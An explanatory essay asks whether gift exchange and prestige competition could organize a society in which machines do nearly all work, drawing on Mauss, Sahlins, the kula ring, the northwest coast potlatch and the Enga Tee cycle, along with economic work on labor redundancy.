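# Can gift exchange and prestige competition organize a society that no longer needs human labor?

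## What are gift exchange and prestige competition, and what would they have to do?

Gift exchange is giving without an agreed price, with the shared expectation that the receiver will accept the gift and later give something back. Prestige competition is rivalry for standing, here mainly by giving, hosting or contributing more than others. Anthropologists have found the two together in many places. The best-known cases are the kula, in which islanders off eastern New Guinea passed shell valuables from partner to partner, and the potlatch, a feast at which chiefs on the northwest coast of North America gave away or destroyed wealth. Sponsored festivals and open-source software, which programmers write and share without charge, loosely resemble these cases.

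In a post-labor society, machines do nearly all economically necessary work more cheaply than people can. In a town in such a society, machines would grow the food, build the houses and look after the sick, and any service a resident could offer would be available from a machine for less. But someone would still have to persuade forty people to turn out for the choir, only one family could have the house on the headland, and the woman who used to run the clinic would still want to be useful. Wages and careers used to handle many of these problems. The question is whether gifts, and the standing they earn, could do so instead.

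### Giving, accepting, returning

The classic account of gift exchange is *The Gift* (Mauss, 2002), a translation of a 1925 essay by the French sociologist Marcel Mauss. He argued that in the societies he compared, presents were voluntary in theory but compulsory in practice. People had to give, and withholding a present or leaving somebody off the guest list came close to a declaration of war. They also had to accept, and the Dayaks of Borneo even had a duty to share in any meal they attended or had seen being prepared. Recipients then had to give something in return.

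Mauss took one explanation of why people return gifts from Tamati Ranaipiri, a Maori expert, who attributed it to the *hau*, the spirit of the thing given. Suppose Ana gives Ben a valuable, Ben passes it to Carl, and Carl later gives Ben something for it. In his account, Ben must give Carl's present to Ana because it is the *hau* of what she gave, and if he keeps it he risks serious harm or even death. In Samoa, someone who failed to reciprocate lost *mana*, the authority and honor that came with wealth.

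Material gain was often beside the point. A Samoan couple ended the festivities for a birth no richer than before, in a report that Mauss quotes, but they had seen a mass of property assembled in their son's honor. In the Andaman Islands, families and local groups could make their own tools, and the aim of giving presents was friendly feeling between two people. This is encouraging for a society of abundance, since here people kept up an exchange that they did not strictly need. (The encouragement has limits. The same meetings also moved ochre and seafood one way and forest products the other.)

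Mauss noted that nobody can return a shared meal on the spot, so a gift also opens a period of credit. In *Stone Age Economics*, a 1972 collection, the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins wrote that an unreturned gift keeps a relationship going because the two people have unfinished business and a reason to stay on good terms. It also puts one of them at a disadvantage. Among the Gahuka-Gama of highland New Guinea, a debtor had to be careful around the giver or risk ridicule. The same delay creates both the bond and the debt, so it is hard to keep one and abolish the other. A person who repays at once clears the debt but also removes the reason to meet again. Sahlins described trading partners who gave a visitor more than the visitor's goods were worth, which helped bring about another meeting.

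Some gifts allow no return. In her foreword to Mauss's essay, the anthropologist Mary Douglas recalled that newcomers at a charitable foundation where she had worked quickly learned that recipients do not like the giver. She attributed this to the donor wanting nothing back, which puts the recipient outside any mutual tie. A monthly payment from whoever owns the machines could have the same effect, unless people came to see it as something they were owed.

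### Gifts, sales and common stores

In a sale the parties agree on a price, and once the buyer has paid they owe each other nothing. The seller gives up all rights in the object, while a gift stays attached in some sense to the person who gave it. The anthropologist Chris Gregory used this idea, called inalienability, to distinguish gifts from sales, and New World Encyclopedia's *Marcel Mauss* treats it as central to Mauss's view of the gift. Barter resembles a sale without money, in that people swap goods directly, usually with some haggling, and need have no further dealings.

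Mauss thought that barter and sale had both grown out of gift exchange, as people shortened the wait for the return or fixed its date. Legal historians of his day put barter first and credit last. Mauss's evidence was that every surviving archaic society had some form of credit, which shows that credit is old but not that barter and sale grew out of gifts. Gifts and trade also overlap in practice. Bronislaw Malinowski, the ethnographer of the kula, found so many intermediate forms in the Trobriand Islands that he said it was impossible to draw a fixed line between the two.

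Sahlins therefore described a spectrum of reciprocity, whose types can be distinguished by what happens when the receiver gives nothing back. Under generalized reciprocity, within a family or a close circle, nobody states what the receiver owes or when, and goods may flow one way for years. Under balanced reciprocity, people expect a return of customary equal worth within a limited time, and the relationship suffers if it doesn't arrive. Negative reciprocity is the attempt to get something for nothing, by anything from hard bargaining to theft.

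Which form of exchange people used depended heavily on kinship and distance. The Siuai of Bougainville shared with close relatives, lent to more distant ones, and dealt with strangers by hard bargaining and deceit. Sahlins offered such cases as illustrations, not proof, and conceded that there were exceptions. A rule of sharing could also exist mostly in name. Among the Siriono of Bolivia, a hunter was not supposed to eat his own kill, yet sharing was rare and full of mistrust, and a big catch put the hunter in a worse mood. Even so, the pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to run a large society on gifts, because the form of giving that best tolerates a receiver with nothing to return also extends least far beyond close relatives.

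Pooling is another way to move goods without selling them. Members of a group hand things over to a center, which divides them up again. Households do this with food, and chiefs did it on a larger scale. Malinowski compared the chief to a tribal banker and saw his storehouse as the prototype of public finance. For Sahlins, the social difference was that reciprocity runs between two sides, while pooling happens inside one group with a boundary and a center. A machine economy looks more like pooling. The large difference is that machines would fill the store, whereas the chief needed his people to fill his.

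### Standing, and goods that only some can have

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), distinguished two ways to get to the top of a group. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, while prestige rests on deference that others grant freely. Henrich and Gil-White explained prestige by the way people learn. Learners benefit from copying the most successful person around, and copying works better from close by, so they flatter and defer to that person to stay near. Newcomers can then see who receives deference and use that to decide whom to copy.

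The last step can reinforce itself because good leaders are hard to identify, so people watch whom others defer to and tend to follow suit. Thomas Morgan gave this explanation in ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026). He led the work for *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026).

Prestige matters for cooperation as well as for rank. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) presents formal models of how leaders with prestige might foster cooperation, prompted by anthropological reports from a range of societies. The "big man" of the title is a New Guinea leader who holds no inherited office and owes his influence to organizing exchanges and attracting supporters. Sahlins wrote that where ranks already exist, as with chiefs, "to be noble is to be generous," but where people must earn them,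 as big men do, "to be generous is to be noble." A big man built his following himself, and it fell apart when he died.

It can be hard to tell whether a generous leader has prestige or dominance. According to Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, prestige typically tracks a person's ability to confer benefits, and giving confers benefits. But a man who defers because he cannot repay a gift does not defer quite freely. Mauss described chiefs who gave in order to humiliate, and peoples among whom a defaulter could lose his freedom. A reasonable test is whether the receiver could refuse the gift, or leave the giver, without losing much. By that test, a good deal of historical gift-giving falls somewhere between prestige and dominance.

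High rank is also a positional good, something whose value depends on others having less of it. The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), contrasting it with the material economy, where higher productivity can keep adding to output. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* includes top jobs, desirable neighborhoods and front seats at the opera among its examples. No rise in productivity can make everyone president of the company. Machines could supply every family in the imaginary town with an excellent house, but they could not put every house on the headland.

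Hirsch expected status to account for a growing share of what people get out of consumption as they become richer. This sounds plausible, since a tenth coat adds little while first place keeps its appeal. But *Are there social limits to growth?*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper, argues that prices also change as a society grows richer, and that their effect may more than cancel the shift toward status. So theory alone gives no reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. Positional goods stay scarce amid abundance, but we would need evidence to know whether people would compete harder for them.

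### When labor no longer pays for itself

"Nobody's labor is needed" can mean several things, and the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, separated them. Let $F(\ell, m)$ be what an economy produces with labor $\ell$ and machines $m$, let each unit of machines cost 1 to use, and let $c_0$ be the cost of keeping a worker alive. Labor is redundant in the strong sense if, for any amount of labor in use, there is some number of extra machines $\Delta m$ such that

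$$F(0,\, m+\Delta m) \ge F(\ell, m) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta m < c_0\,\ell.$$

In words, machines can replace all the workers without loss of output, and they cost less than the workers' bare subsistence. The second condition is essential because a machine that can do any job but costs a billion dollars doesn't threaten anyone's wage. But if its cost halved every two years, it would fall to about a thousand dollars in 40 years.

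Redundancy in the weak sense requires only that the competitive wage, which equals the output added by one more unit of labor, fall below subsistence: $F_\ell(\ell, m) < c_0$. This can happen while people remain indispensable. Korinek and Juelfs imagined an economy in which a worker must switch on the machines each morning but there is almost no use for anyone else. Whether or not people remain indispensable, jobs might still exist but would not pay enough to live on.

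In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs judged that AI was nowhere near able to do all human work. Their description of the technology is now badly out of date. As of December 2026, AI agents complete software and research projects that required skilled people in 2022. But labor as a whole has not become redundant in either sense, and wages are still the main income of most working-age people.

Some jobs could survive even very capable machines. Korinek and Juelfs used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people want a human to do because the worker is human, with priests, judges and lawmakers as possible examples. Such jobs would support many people only if customers could tell humans from machines, still preferred humans, and could afford to pay them. Gifts are similar in that it matters who gives them as well as what they are.

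### Four tasks

A gift system that replaced wages would have to supply people, secure cooperation, allocate status and give meaning. Supply is the hardest to fake, because food, housing and care have to reach everyone, including people who have no exchange partners and nothing to offer. Cooperation requires people to turn up and keep their promises without an employer paying them, even for neighbors they do not especially like. Allocating status includes deciding who gets scarce land, such as a headland, preferably without ruining the losers or requiring a bigger feast every year.

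Providing meaning is the task that economists have most openly left to others. Work gives people structure and purpose as well as pay, and Korinek and Juelfs counted social connections and political stability among its possible benefits to people other than the worker. They conjectured that, in the long run, society would do better to find other sources of these benefits than to keep people in jobs to provide them. Gift exchange is one candidate. It could succeed at providing meaning and fail at supply, or the reverse, so a single verdict on the gift economy would hide important differences between the tasks.

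Every gift society on record still needed human labor, so all the evidence is by analogy. The northwest coast feasts consumed what people had caught and stored through the summer and autumn. Need also gave people a motive to share. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote of the Nuer, cattle herders of the upper Nile, that "it is scarcity and not sufficiency that makes people generous," since whoever gives today may go hungry and need help tomorrow. If this is also true of other societies, machines that ended scarcity would remove a reason to give.

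Sahlins quoted him with approval but also included a case that suggests the opposite. A band of San foragers in the Kalahari gathered almost three hundred pounds of tsi nuts and at once began giving them to one another, first by the sack, then over the following days in small piles and handfuls, and finally as cooked food. Plenty prompted the giving, but these people knew drought and famine and could expect to need each other again before long.

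## How did the kula and the potlatch hold people together?

The main gifts in the kula were necklaces of red shell discs and armshells, rings of polished white shell. Neither had much practical use, since people hardly ever wore them and about nine in ten armshells were too small even for a child. Yet men crossed dangerous water to get them, and Malinowski (1920), in *Kula; the Circulating Exchange of Valuables*, reported that an islander would give as much as £20 for a good one.

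### A voyage to Dobu

The kula joined communities on a rough circle of islands. Ziegler (2007), in *The Kula Ring of Bronislaw Malinowski*, counted 18 communities in seven language areas, with no common government. Necklaces traveled clockwise and armshells counterclockwise, so a man received necklaces from one side and passed them on to the other, and did the reverse with armshells. A piece usually took two to ten years to complete the circle.

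A man in the kula could exchange only with his partners. An old chief in Sinaketa, a large village in the Trobriand Islands, had about a hundred partners to the south and about as many to the north and east, while a young commoner had only a few. A partnership lasted for life and then passed to the heirs. Newcomers needed an introduction from someone already in the kula, usually a close relative. Many men never took part. An overseas partner also hosted and protected his visitor in a place where the visitor had good reason to be afraid.

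Suppose a Sinaketa man has a fine pair of armshells when a fleet arrives from Dobu, a district to the south. He blows a conch shell, presents the armshells to his Dobuan partner, and says he expects a big necklace later. The next year he sails to Dobu. If his partner has a necklace of equal quality, the partner hands it over and settles the debt. If not, the partner gives a smaller necklace as a sign of good faith. The Sinaketa man must repay that gift with small armshells, and the main debt stays open. Nobody bargains over what the pieces are worth. The man who owes the return decides what is good enough, and his partner can complain but cannot make him give more.

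Work on the canoes began in August or September, and the voyage set out between February and April. The Sinaketans first toured the northern part of their own island to collect armshells, along with combs, baskets and other trade goods. Each canoe's owner observed sexual taboos and performed magic to soften the minds of the Dobuans and make them generous. About ten miles out, the fleet stopped on a sandbank, where the owners distributed food to their crews. Anyone who accepted it had to carry on with the voyage even in bad weather, so the meal bound the crew much as an employment contract would. The sailors then faced squalls, reefs and, they believed, flying witches who attacked shipwrecked men.

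The visitors carried presents and trade goods but no kula valuables. In Dobu, the hosts met them with necklaces, and each visitor went to the house of his main partner. They stayed several days and coaxed more necklaces out of their hosts with gifts and magic. About a year later, the Dobuans sailed to Sinaketa to receive valuables in their turn. More than a thousand valuables could change hands on a big expedition. Because the return always waited for a later voyage, someone always had a reason to sail.

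The best pieces had names and histories known all around the ring. When one arrived in a district, the holder's partners competed for it with pigs, yams or ceremonial axe blades. He could show it off, tell the story of how he got it, and let people wonder who would get it next, but he could not keep it. A man who held a piece for more than a year or two seemed stingy, and some districts had a reputation for being "slow" and "hard." Malinowski likened the valuables to sporting trophies. A famous armshell was a positional good, since only one man could have it at a time, but the duty to pass it on let many men have it in turn. The imaginary town could in principle rotate the house on the headland in the same way, although families get attached to their houses.

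### Barter alongside the gifts

The same voyages carried a large trade in useful things. The islanders had a separate word, *gimwali*, for barter with haggling, and they criticized a man by saying that he did his kula as if it were *gimwali*. In Dobu, the visitors acquired rattan, belts, cassowary feathers, wood for spears, obsidian and red ochre. They exchanged even these goods as gifts and return gifts with their partners, but haggled with everybody else in the village. On the way home they dived for the shell used to make the red discs and bought pots in the Amphlett Islands.

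People in the kula exchanged shells to build alliances and win fame, and met their daily needs through gardens and ordinary trade. The large islands grew more food than their people could eat. Some of the small ones could not feed themselves, and their people lived partly by making pots or canoes and by carrying other people's goods between islands. Gifts would have a similar role in a post-labor society, with machines in place of the gardens. The kula would be a good precedent if the shell exchange could exist without the ordinary trade, but several scholars have thought that it existed for the sake of that trade.

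### Trust without a state

*The enigma of the kula ring* (Landa, 1983) treats the gifts as a source of law and order among people who had no state. Landa's book *Trust, Ethnicity, and Identity* makes the general argument that it matters who a trader is when nobody can rely on the law to enforce a contract. A man who lands on a strange beach with a canoe full of goods risks robbery and has no court to go to. If he is the lifelong partner of someone in the village, at least one person there has something to lose when others mistreat him. The partnership saves both sides some of the work of checking on strangers and guarding against them.

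This explains why people would keep such a system once they had it, but how it began is harder to explain. Ziegler considered two groups that would both gain from trade, each unsure whether the other would attack. A norm of returning gifts could not have reassured them, since at first it might have covered relatives but not foreigners. He built a computer simulation with three linked processes, in which trade develops, peaceful relations spread, and ceremonial gifts come to signal peaceful intentions. A visitor can fake this signal by accepting the gifts and robbing the host later. Reputation limits such deception, and in the kula it could travel far because people knew the names of their partners' partners.

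A simulation can show that certain assumptions about behavior would produce a ring like the kula, but not that the real one began that way. Ziegler judged that the gains from trade were the basic reason the kula arose. He thought prestige competition played little part in its origin and a larger part in maintaining and changing it.

Several Trobriand villages had no part in the kula, yet they owned canoes and traded energetically overseas, which is awkward for this view. The shells may have made trade safer, but trade was possible without them. Kula participants also treated the trade as incidental, and they fixed their dates and performed nearly all their magic for the sake of the shells. Trade could still have sustained the kula, because people's reasons for doing something need not be the reasons the custom survives. Whether it did matters for a society with automated production. Machines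 that made every island self-sufficient would have undermined the kula if it depended on trade, but not if the love of famous shells was enough to sustain it.

The trust was also far from complete. Malinowski mentioned squabbles, resentments and even feuds over kula exchanges, and people on Woodlark Island, another part of the ring, told a later ethnographer that the only way to get ahead was to lie. Ziegler quotes a man who said he had become great by holding up other people's exchanges for a year while he used the valuables to expand his own. He did not dare do it for longer, because he needed his partners the next year and nobody would have trusted him again.

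### One potlatch, from the claim to the return

The potlatch put larger things at stake than the kula, including fishing rights. It is also harder to generalize about, because the peoples of the northwest coast, from the Alaska panhandle to the Columbia River, held many kinds of feast, often with separate names. Bracken, in *The Potlatch Papers*, argued that "the potlatch" was an invention of the Canadian law meant to destroy it. This is a strong claim, but the potlatch did prove hard to define in law. After the first arrest, in 1889, the chief justice of British Columbia released the prisoner and complained that the law's definition was too vague.

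Much of the detailed evidence about the potlatch comes from the Kwakwaka'wakw of Vancouver Island and the nearby mainland, whom older books call the Kwakiutl. Risdale calls them the most extensively studied of the potlatching peoples in *A Discussion of the Potlach and Social Structure*. Their potlatches were not necessarily typical, and observers recorded them during a period of upheaval, when the gifts were growing fast. The sequence below is a composite.

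An heir could hold a potlatch to take a dead chief's name. Potlatches could also mark a marriage, a new house or a memorial pole, or follow an accident or insult that had embarrassed the host. A chief's name carried a ranked seat at feasts and rights to particular fishing, hunting and berry grounds, which the heir would hold on behalf of a kin group of perhaps a hundred people. To prepare, he and his relatives spent a long time assembling blankets, canoes and preserved food, partly by borrowing.

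In an early description, Franz Boas, the main ethnographer of the Kwakwaka'wakw, presented the potlatch as a way of acquiring rank. The anthropologist Henry Kammler objected that "validating" would have been the better word, because the eldest child normally inherited the position and people knew this long before the name changed hands. An ordinary man could not usually gain high rank by giving gifts, and in Sahlins's terms, the host had to be generous because he was noble.

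Guests from another tribe came to a potlatch in winter, after the salmon harvest, and stayed for days or weeks of feasting and dancing. The host displayed his family's masks and dances, recounted its history, and stated his claims before them. He then gave them presents, with the most valuable going to those of highest rank. Johnsen (2016) explains in *The Potlatch as Fractional Reserve Banking* that guests who accepted these gifts without objecting could not dispute the claims later.

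The guests were paid witnesses in a society without a land registry. Roth (2002), in *goods, names, and selves*, made the link between payment and claim explicit for the Tsimshian, who lived farther north. When someone took over a dead person's name, the household goods given to the witnesses measured the worth of the territory and crests. The distribution also ranked the guests. If a chief received less than the man beside him, everyone in the house could see that he had lower standing.

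The guests would later hold potlatches of their own, where the host could expect something back. A chief who gave too little in return, or nothing, lost standing to the more generous man. The return feast had no fixed date, but people saw a chief who put it off for too long much as they saw any other debtor.

The most valuable objects were coppers, shield-shaped sheets of beaten copper about two feet long and often engraved. They belonged to individual nobles and could pass from one kin group to another. Chiefs bought and sold the important ones for great numbers of blankets, so one person could carry a large amount of wealth. A chief could also break a copper, in effect challenging a rival to destroy something of equal value. Johnsen reproduces a speech in which a man pointed to the copper in his hand and said that his people used to fight with weapons but now fought with it. Another speaker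 agreed that they "fight with property."

### Property, insurance or religion?

Johnsen thinks the potlatch enforced property rights, above all in salmon. Pacific salmon return to the river where they hatched. Beyond a certain point, fishing a river harder reduces the catch it can sustain. A group that lets enough fish spawn will have more later, but only if its neighbors do not take them in the meantime. Claiming a river publicly before paid witnesses helped establish who owned it, and neighbors who could expect regular gifts had less to gain from a raid.

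Johnsen later found some support for this inland, where salmon had to pass many groups on their way upstream. No single group there could control a run, and potlatching was much less formal. A related rule required chiefs to share their income with one another, so each chief gained less from overfishing. Trosper (1998), in *Incentive Systems that Support Sustainability*, considered this rule the major reason that Indigenous management sustained the fisheries better than the systems that followed.

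Even so, it is hard to know how much the gifts reduced fighting. Groups on the coast fought wars over salmon streams. The speaker who agreed with the man holding the copper said that wealth had replaced bloodshed after white people came, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the potlatch and how much to colonial power.

Johnsen also suggested that the potlatch worked like a bank that lends out most of its deposits, which is safe as long as the depositors do not all withdraw their money at once. Chiefs could likewise owe one another more blankets than existed, because the returns came due at different times. This credit could have paid for useful investments. He called his evidence "preliminary, casual, and thin" and added that nothing in the historical record refutes the idea, but that is weak support. More recently he has included insurance among the potlatch's functions, since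 a group that has been generous can ask others for help in a bad year.

Other anthropologists had already proposed something similar for food. In 1960, Wayne Suttles described how a Coast Salish family with surplus food took it to its in-laws and received blankets or other wealth in return, which it could later give away at a potlatch to gain prestige. In 1965, Stuart Piddocke argued that a southern Kwakiutl group with a good catch could exchange food for wealth and then use the wealth to gain prestige, while a group with a bad catch could exchange its wealth for food. The chiefs were pursuing status, but their exchanges moved food from places that had plenty to places that had run short.

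The food-sharing account is more convincing for the exchanges between in-laws that led up to a potlatch than for the great distributions at the potlatch itself. A delegation that went to Ottawa to plead against the potlatch ban did tell officials that the distributions helped feed people who would otherwise be destitute, but it had reason to stress the custom's usefulness. The gifts at the potlatch went by rank, not need, and many of them were blankets. The coast was also unusually rich in food, and preparing a potlatch was a considerable strain. Inland, the potlatch spread among the Carrier while trade with the coast was making them richer, which suggests that the custom followed surplus more than it relieved hunger.

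Irving Goldman rejected economic explanations of this kind. In *The Mouth of Heaven* (1975), he reread the texts that Boas and his collaborator George Hunt had collected, and interpreted the exchanges as religious acts. In his account, names, crests and animal skins carried powers that came from ancestral and animal beings, and people kept those powers in circulation by giving. Goldman had earlier portrayed the Kwakiutl as obsessed with rivalry. His later reading gives more weight to the participants' own statements, and it explains why the proper dance and mask were so important. But Boas wrote far more about ceremony than about how it related to food and work, so religion was bound to be prominent in the texts. The religious reading also doesn't rule out economic motives, since a sacred name could carry the right to a salmon stream.

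There is a similar dispute about the kula. Malinowski thought that the spirits of the dead had little influence on the living, whereas Mosko, in *Baloma*, gives ancestral spirits the main role in kula magic. If Goldman and Mosko are even partly right, the people in these exchanges thought they were dealing with spirits as well as one another. Copying the feasts would not give a modern town those beliefs.

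### What would survive automation?

Whichever interpretation is right, both systems relied on people remembering what had happened. The Canadian ban interfered with this. To avoid arrest, some communities moved their potlatches to remote inlets, and others held the feast and dances first and handed over the gifts later, in private. Johnsen notes that this was hard on the participants, who relied on public witness to record who owed what. Machines could keep such records at almost no cost, but a recording would not commit the guests to the host's claim, as accepting the gifts did.

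It is harder to predict whether a post-labor society would have stable exchange partners. Kula partners knew that they or their heirs would meet again, and a group with a salmon river was unlikely to leave it. In a post-labor society, people would no longer have to move for a job, which favors lasting ties. But they could also take their income anywhere, so they could easily move away from a neighbor to whom they owed a favor.

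Penalties for failing to reciprocate would be much weaker in the town with machines. A man who cheated in the kula could lose his partners, and with them his safe landing overseas. A chief who failed to return gifts weakened his standing in a society where rank and fishing rights went together. In the town, someone who never returned an invitation would still eat well and see a doctor. The others could gossip about him and stop inviting him. That may be enough to deter people who care about their neighbors' opinion, but the rest could ignore it without losing much.

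The need for allies and insurance would shrink most, at least if everyone had a secure share of what the machines produced. Nobody would need a partner in Dobu to get obsidian, or in-laws with a better salmon run. But even reliable machines would not settle who was entitled to scarce things, and the potlatch seems more relevant to that problem than the kula. The family on the headland could get its food, furniture and roof repairs from machines, but it would still need the neighbors to accept that it owned the house.

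## What happened when gift societies suddenly grew richer?

A new crop, a fur company's trading post and shells flown in by airplane have each made a gift society suddenly richer, but machines never have. The Enga of highland New Guinea are the most useful case because their new wealth arrived long before any outside government did. On the northwest coast of North America, the new wealth came with epidemics and gunboats, so its effects are much harder to separate from theirs.

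### A new crop among the Enga

Most of the early history comes from Enga elders. Between 1985 and 1995 the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and her Enga colleagues collected the oral histories of 110 tribes and used genealogies to put events in order. *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu, 2024) reports that versions from different clans rarely disagreed on major points. But the accounts of the earliest generations are partly legend, and the dates are approximate.

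The sweet potato reached the Enga some 250 to 400 years ago, probably after Portuguese ships carried it from South America to Indonesia. It grew on poorer soil and higher up the mountains than taro, matured faster, and yielded more per acre. Pigs also ate it raw, whereas people had to cook taro for them. A family could now turn spare crops into pigs, which kept for years and could walk to the next village. The population grew too, from perhaps 10,000–20,000 around 1800 to 150,000 in the 1980 census.

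The sweet potato led to migration and war before it led to bigger feasts, as groups from the high country moved down into the valleys to farm. In the Ambum valley, a series of brutal wars drove out 21 clans, and 22 others took their land. Elders remembered the causes of 31 wars from before the sweet potato arrived, and none had started over land. In later generations, land disputes were among the most common causes of war.

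The average household didn't want more pigs either, because raising them meant years of drudgery. Ambitious men saw the pigs' value as a currency sooner, and it took them a lot of cajoling to persuade everyone else. They created demand for the surplus that the crop made possible partly through ritual. The Kepele, an ancestor cult, periodically gathered the scattered clans of western Enga for days of feasting, and every man had to contribute exactly one pig. This gave each household a reason to raise pigs and prevented anyone from using the occasion to outdo his neighbors.

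### How the Tee cycle worked

The Tee cycle (pronounced "tay") began in eastern Enga. In the legend of its origin, three women wanted to marry Kitalini, a handsome young man with no pigs and no brothers to help him. He sent word along the trade routes asking for pigs, and within four days he had enough to pay for all three marriages. Later he repaid his helpers at a public gathering, where he gave the pigs that had come along one route to people from another.

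Wiessner and colleagues interpret this as a financial invention. Previously, a man who needed to make a large payment relied on close relatives. Kitalini, who represents a tribe trying to keep control of the trade in salt and stone axes, joined partnerships into a chain and borrowed from people several links away.

In its mature form, a cycle had three phases and ideally took four years. If it began at Tambul, in the east, families there first gave piglets, salt, shells or net bags to partners farther west, who gave similar presents to their own partners, and so on to Tetemanda at the western end. These small gifts were requests for larger ones. In the second phase, the main gifts traveled back from west to east, and each clan in turn held a festival at which its members gave live pigs and valuables to their eastern partners. This phase could take half a year or more. In the last phase, the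 people who had received live pigs killed about half of them and sent cooked pork west. The next cycle started from the western end.

The chains let a man give away more pigs than he could raise. A household could raise only five to ten at a time, and big men in most other highland societies could assemble 15 to 25 for a distribution, but some of the greatest Tee leaders gave away 100 to 250 live pigs. Most of those pigs had come from partners and would soon be passed on, so a leader's fame depended on persuading distant people to send their pigs at the right moment. Machines that made pigs free would not by themselves make this skill worthless, but software might.

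Any family could take part. Each chose its own partners and gave its own pigs on the same day as the rest of the clan, and leaders did not pool the wealth. Rows of stakes on the ceremonial ground showed how many pigs each family was giving, and the crowd could see who now owed whom.

For two or three generations the cycle stayed small, with ten to twenty clans taking part, and even the most successful men gave away no more than ten pigs. It grew once the land had filled up. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, a clan that lost a war could usually settle somewhere else. When that became difficult, clans began to compensate their enemies for the men they had killed, as they had long compensated their allies. The payments took two years or more, and the killers' clan had to give more pigs than it owed. The victims' relatives therefore risked losing the remaining pigs if they took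 revenge before the payments were complete.

By the time Europeans arrived in the 1930s, the Tee was one of the largest exchange systems known in any society without a state. One estimate puts it at 40,000 people in 355 clans, and another at 30,000 to 70,000 people in more than 200.

### How war and ritual joined the cycle

In central Enga, people developed the Great Ceremonial Wars, tournaments that lasted for weeks or months. Other clans housed and fed the warriors, who fought by day and courted local women at night. Neither side could win land, and the rules forbade ambushes and the killing of leaders. Only four or five men died in each of the later wars. Afterward, the two sides spent two to four years repaying their hosts with pork, live pigs and valuables. Ambone Mati, who saw two of the last wars, said they were "planned and planted like a garden for the exchanges that would follow."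 After the final Great War, around 1940, more than twenty clans killed between 1,000 and 2,000 pigs in one day.

Leaders whose clans belonged to both systems used pigs from the Tee to compensate their wartime hosts, and pigs from the war exchanges to repay their Tee partners. For a generation or two, these leaders kept the systems apart so that any exchange between the two had to go through them. Many of their pigs came from the north, but they told partners from the east that savages lived there.

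Combining the wars with the Tee made scheduling difficult, because the wars moved at their own pace and the Tee needed agreement among scores of clans. The Yanaitini, a tribe at the western end, solved this by adapting the Kepele into a cult called the Aeatee. Its six stages took four years or longer and marked when each phase of the Tee should begin. Again, every man gave one pig. The ceremonies mended quarrels within the tribe and showed visiting organizers from the east that it was united and rich enough to start a cycle.

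The Tee eventually replaced the Great Wars. The wars had become enormously expensive, and participants saw that the Tee brought in as many pigs without months of fighting. They gave up the wars one at a time in the first half of the twentieth century, in most places reluctantly, because the wars had been exciting. Some young men had cried on the way home when a war ended. But ordinary warfare continued and killed between 15 and 25 percent of men.

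### What the leaders gained

One family's history, told by its descendants, shows how leadership changed. Wambi, who was active around 1850, gave more pigs than anyone else in his clan but made no speeches and wore no fine feathers. His son Kepa gave away about sixty pigs in one Tee. At another festival his clan had so much pork that some rotted and went into the river. Kepa was the first in his clan to use a new counting system that went into the hundreds, while the old one had stopped at twelve. His grandson Kopio said that before then "nobody really knew for sure who was the real kamongo," or big man. Exact counts made it easier to compare rivals, and Kopio thought strong leadership and the Tee had grown together from that point.

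Kepa's son Pendaine was famous along every Tee route, but he spoke little and had one wife. Pendaine's son Lambu, born around 1900, married twelve women and kept about thirty servants, many of them war refugees, poor people or disabled people from other clans. Lambu gave them pigs and land to use, and paid bridewealth when their children married.

The great leaders had no more land than their neighbors and could not order anyone to work for them. Their advantages were contacts, knowledge and marriages into other leading families, and these passed fairly easily from father to son. Of 84 sons of great leaders who reached adulthood, 32 became great leaders themselves. Nobody could name a great leader from before colonial rule who had come from an ordinary or poor family. By the 1930s a small elite held the top positions, although in principle every man could compete.

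Growth also created problems that the old rules could not handle. More live pigs arrived than people could feed, and the Enga may have added the slaughter phase for that reason. When the Great War routes joined the Tee, they brought in 69 more clans and many leaders with their own plans. Rival alliances then fought over when the next cycle should start and which direction it should take. By the early 1950s, rivals routinely used deceit, murder and provoked fights to block each other's cycles. At one meeting Lambu threw leaves at an opponent and told him to close his eyes forever. Some months later a man shot the opponent dead, supposedly by mistake.

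Much of the new abundance went into the exchanges. At the height of the Enga's Tee exchange, pigs ate up to two-thirds of the sweet potato crop. The Enga could have used this more productive crop to work less, but the demand for pigs grew along with the ability to raise them.

### Blankets and empty seats

Kwakwaka'wakw robes once showed the wearer's rank. According to *Kwakwaka'wakw Blankets* (Wasdon, 2019), chiefs' families wore sea otter, lesser nobles wore mountain goat, bear or marmot, and commoners wore cedar bark trimmed with fur. In 1849 the Hudson's Bay Company opened a trading post at Fort Rupert, in Kwakwaka'wakw country. It sold woolen blankets from English mills, which anyone with furs or wages could buy. The blankets soon became the standard potlatch gift.

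According to the French anthropologist Marie Mauzé, the old valuables had been precious because they took so much time and skill to make. Once cheaper trade goods were readily available, hosts had to give more of them, more often, and keep finding new and costlier kinds (*Boas, les Kwagul et le potlatch*, 1986). They gave sewing machines, phonographs and billiard tables as well as blankets.

Some of the gifts were remarkably large. A newspaper report reprinted in *1889, BC* (2023) announced that an old man known as Captain Jim would give away 6,600 blankets, 300 pairs of silver bracelets and 40 large canoes. According to a photograph caption in Open Polar's *Kwakiutl house during a potlatch*, a host gave away 18,000 blankets at the turn of the century. In a contest described in Time's *Art*, chiefs used three coppers (sheets of metal) together worth 39,000 blankets to defeat a man who had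 grown rich by trading with whites. These figures are not comparable enough to show a trend, since the first is a plan, the second comes from a caption, and the third is the value of the coppers. Some later distributions were also made only on account. Mauzé nevertheless had no doubt that the gifts grew.

The population was collapsing at the same time. There were seven or eight thousand Kwakwaka'wakw in 1835. Smallpox, measles, tuberculosis, venereal disease and alcohol reduced their number by three-quarters within fifty years, and by 1924 about a thousand were left. Risdale cites a count of 658 ranked seats, which Boas published in 1925. If the number of seats had stayed constant, there would have been one seat for every eleven or twelve people in 1835, one for every three in 1885, and two for every three people in 1924.

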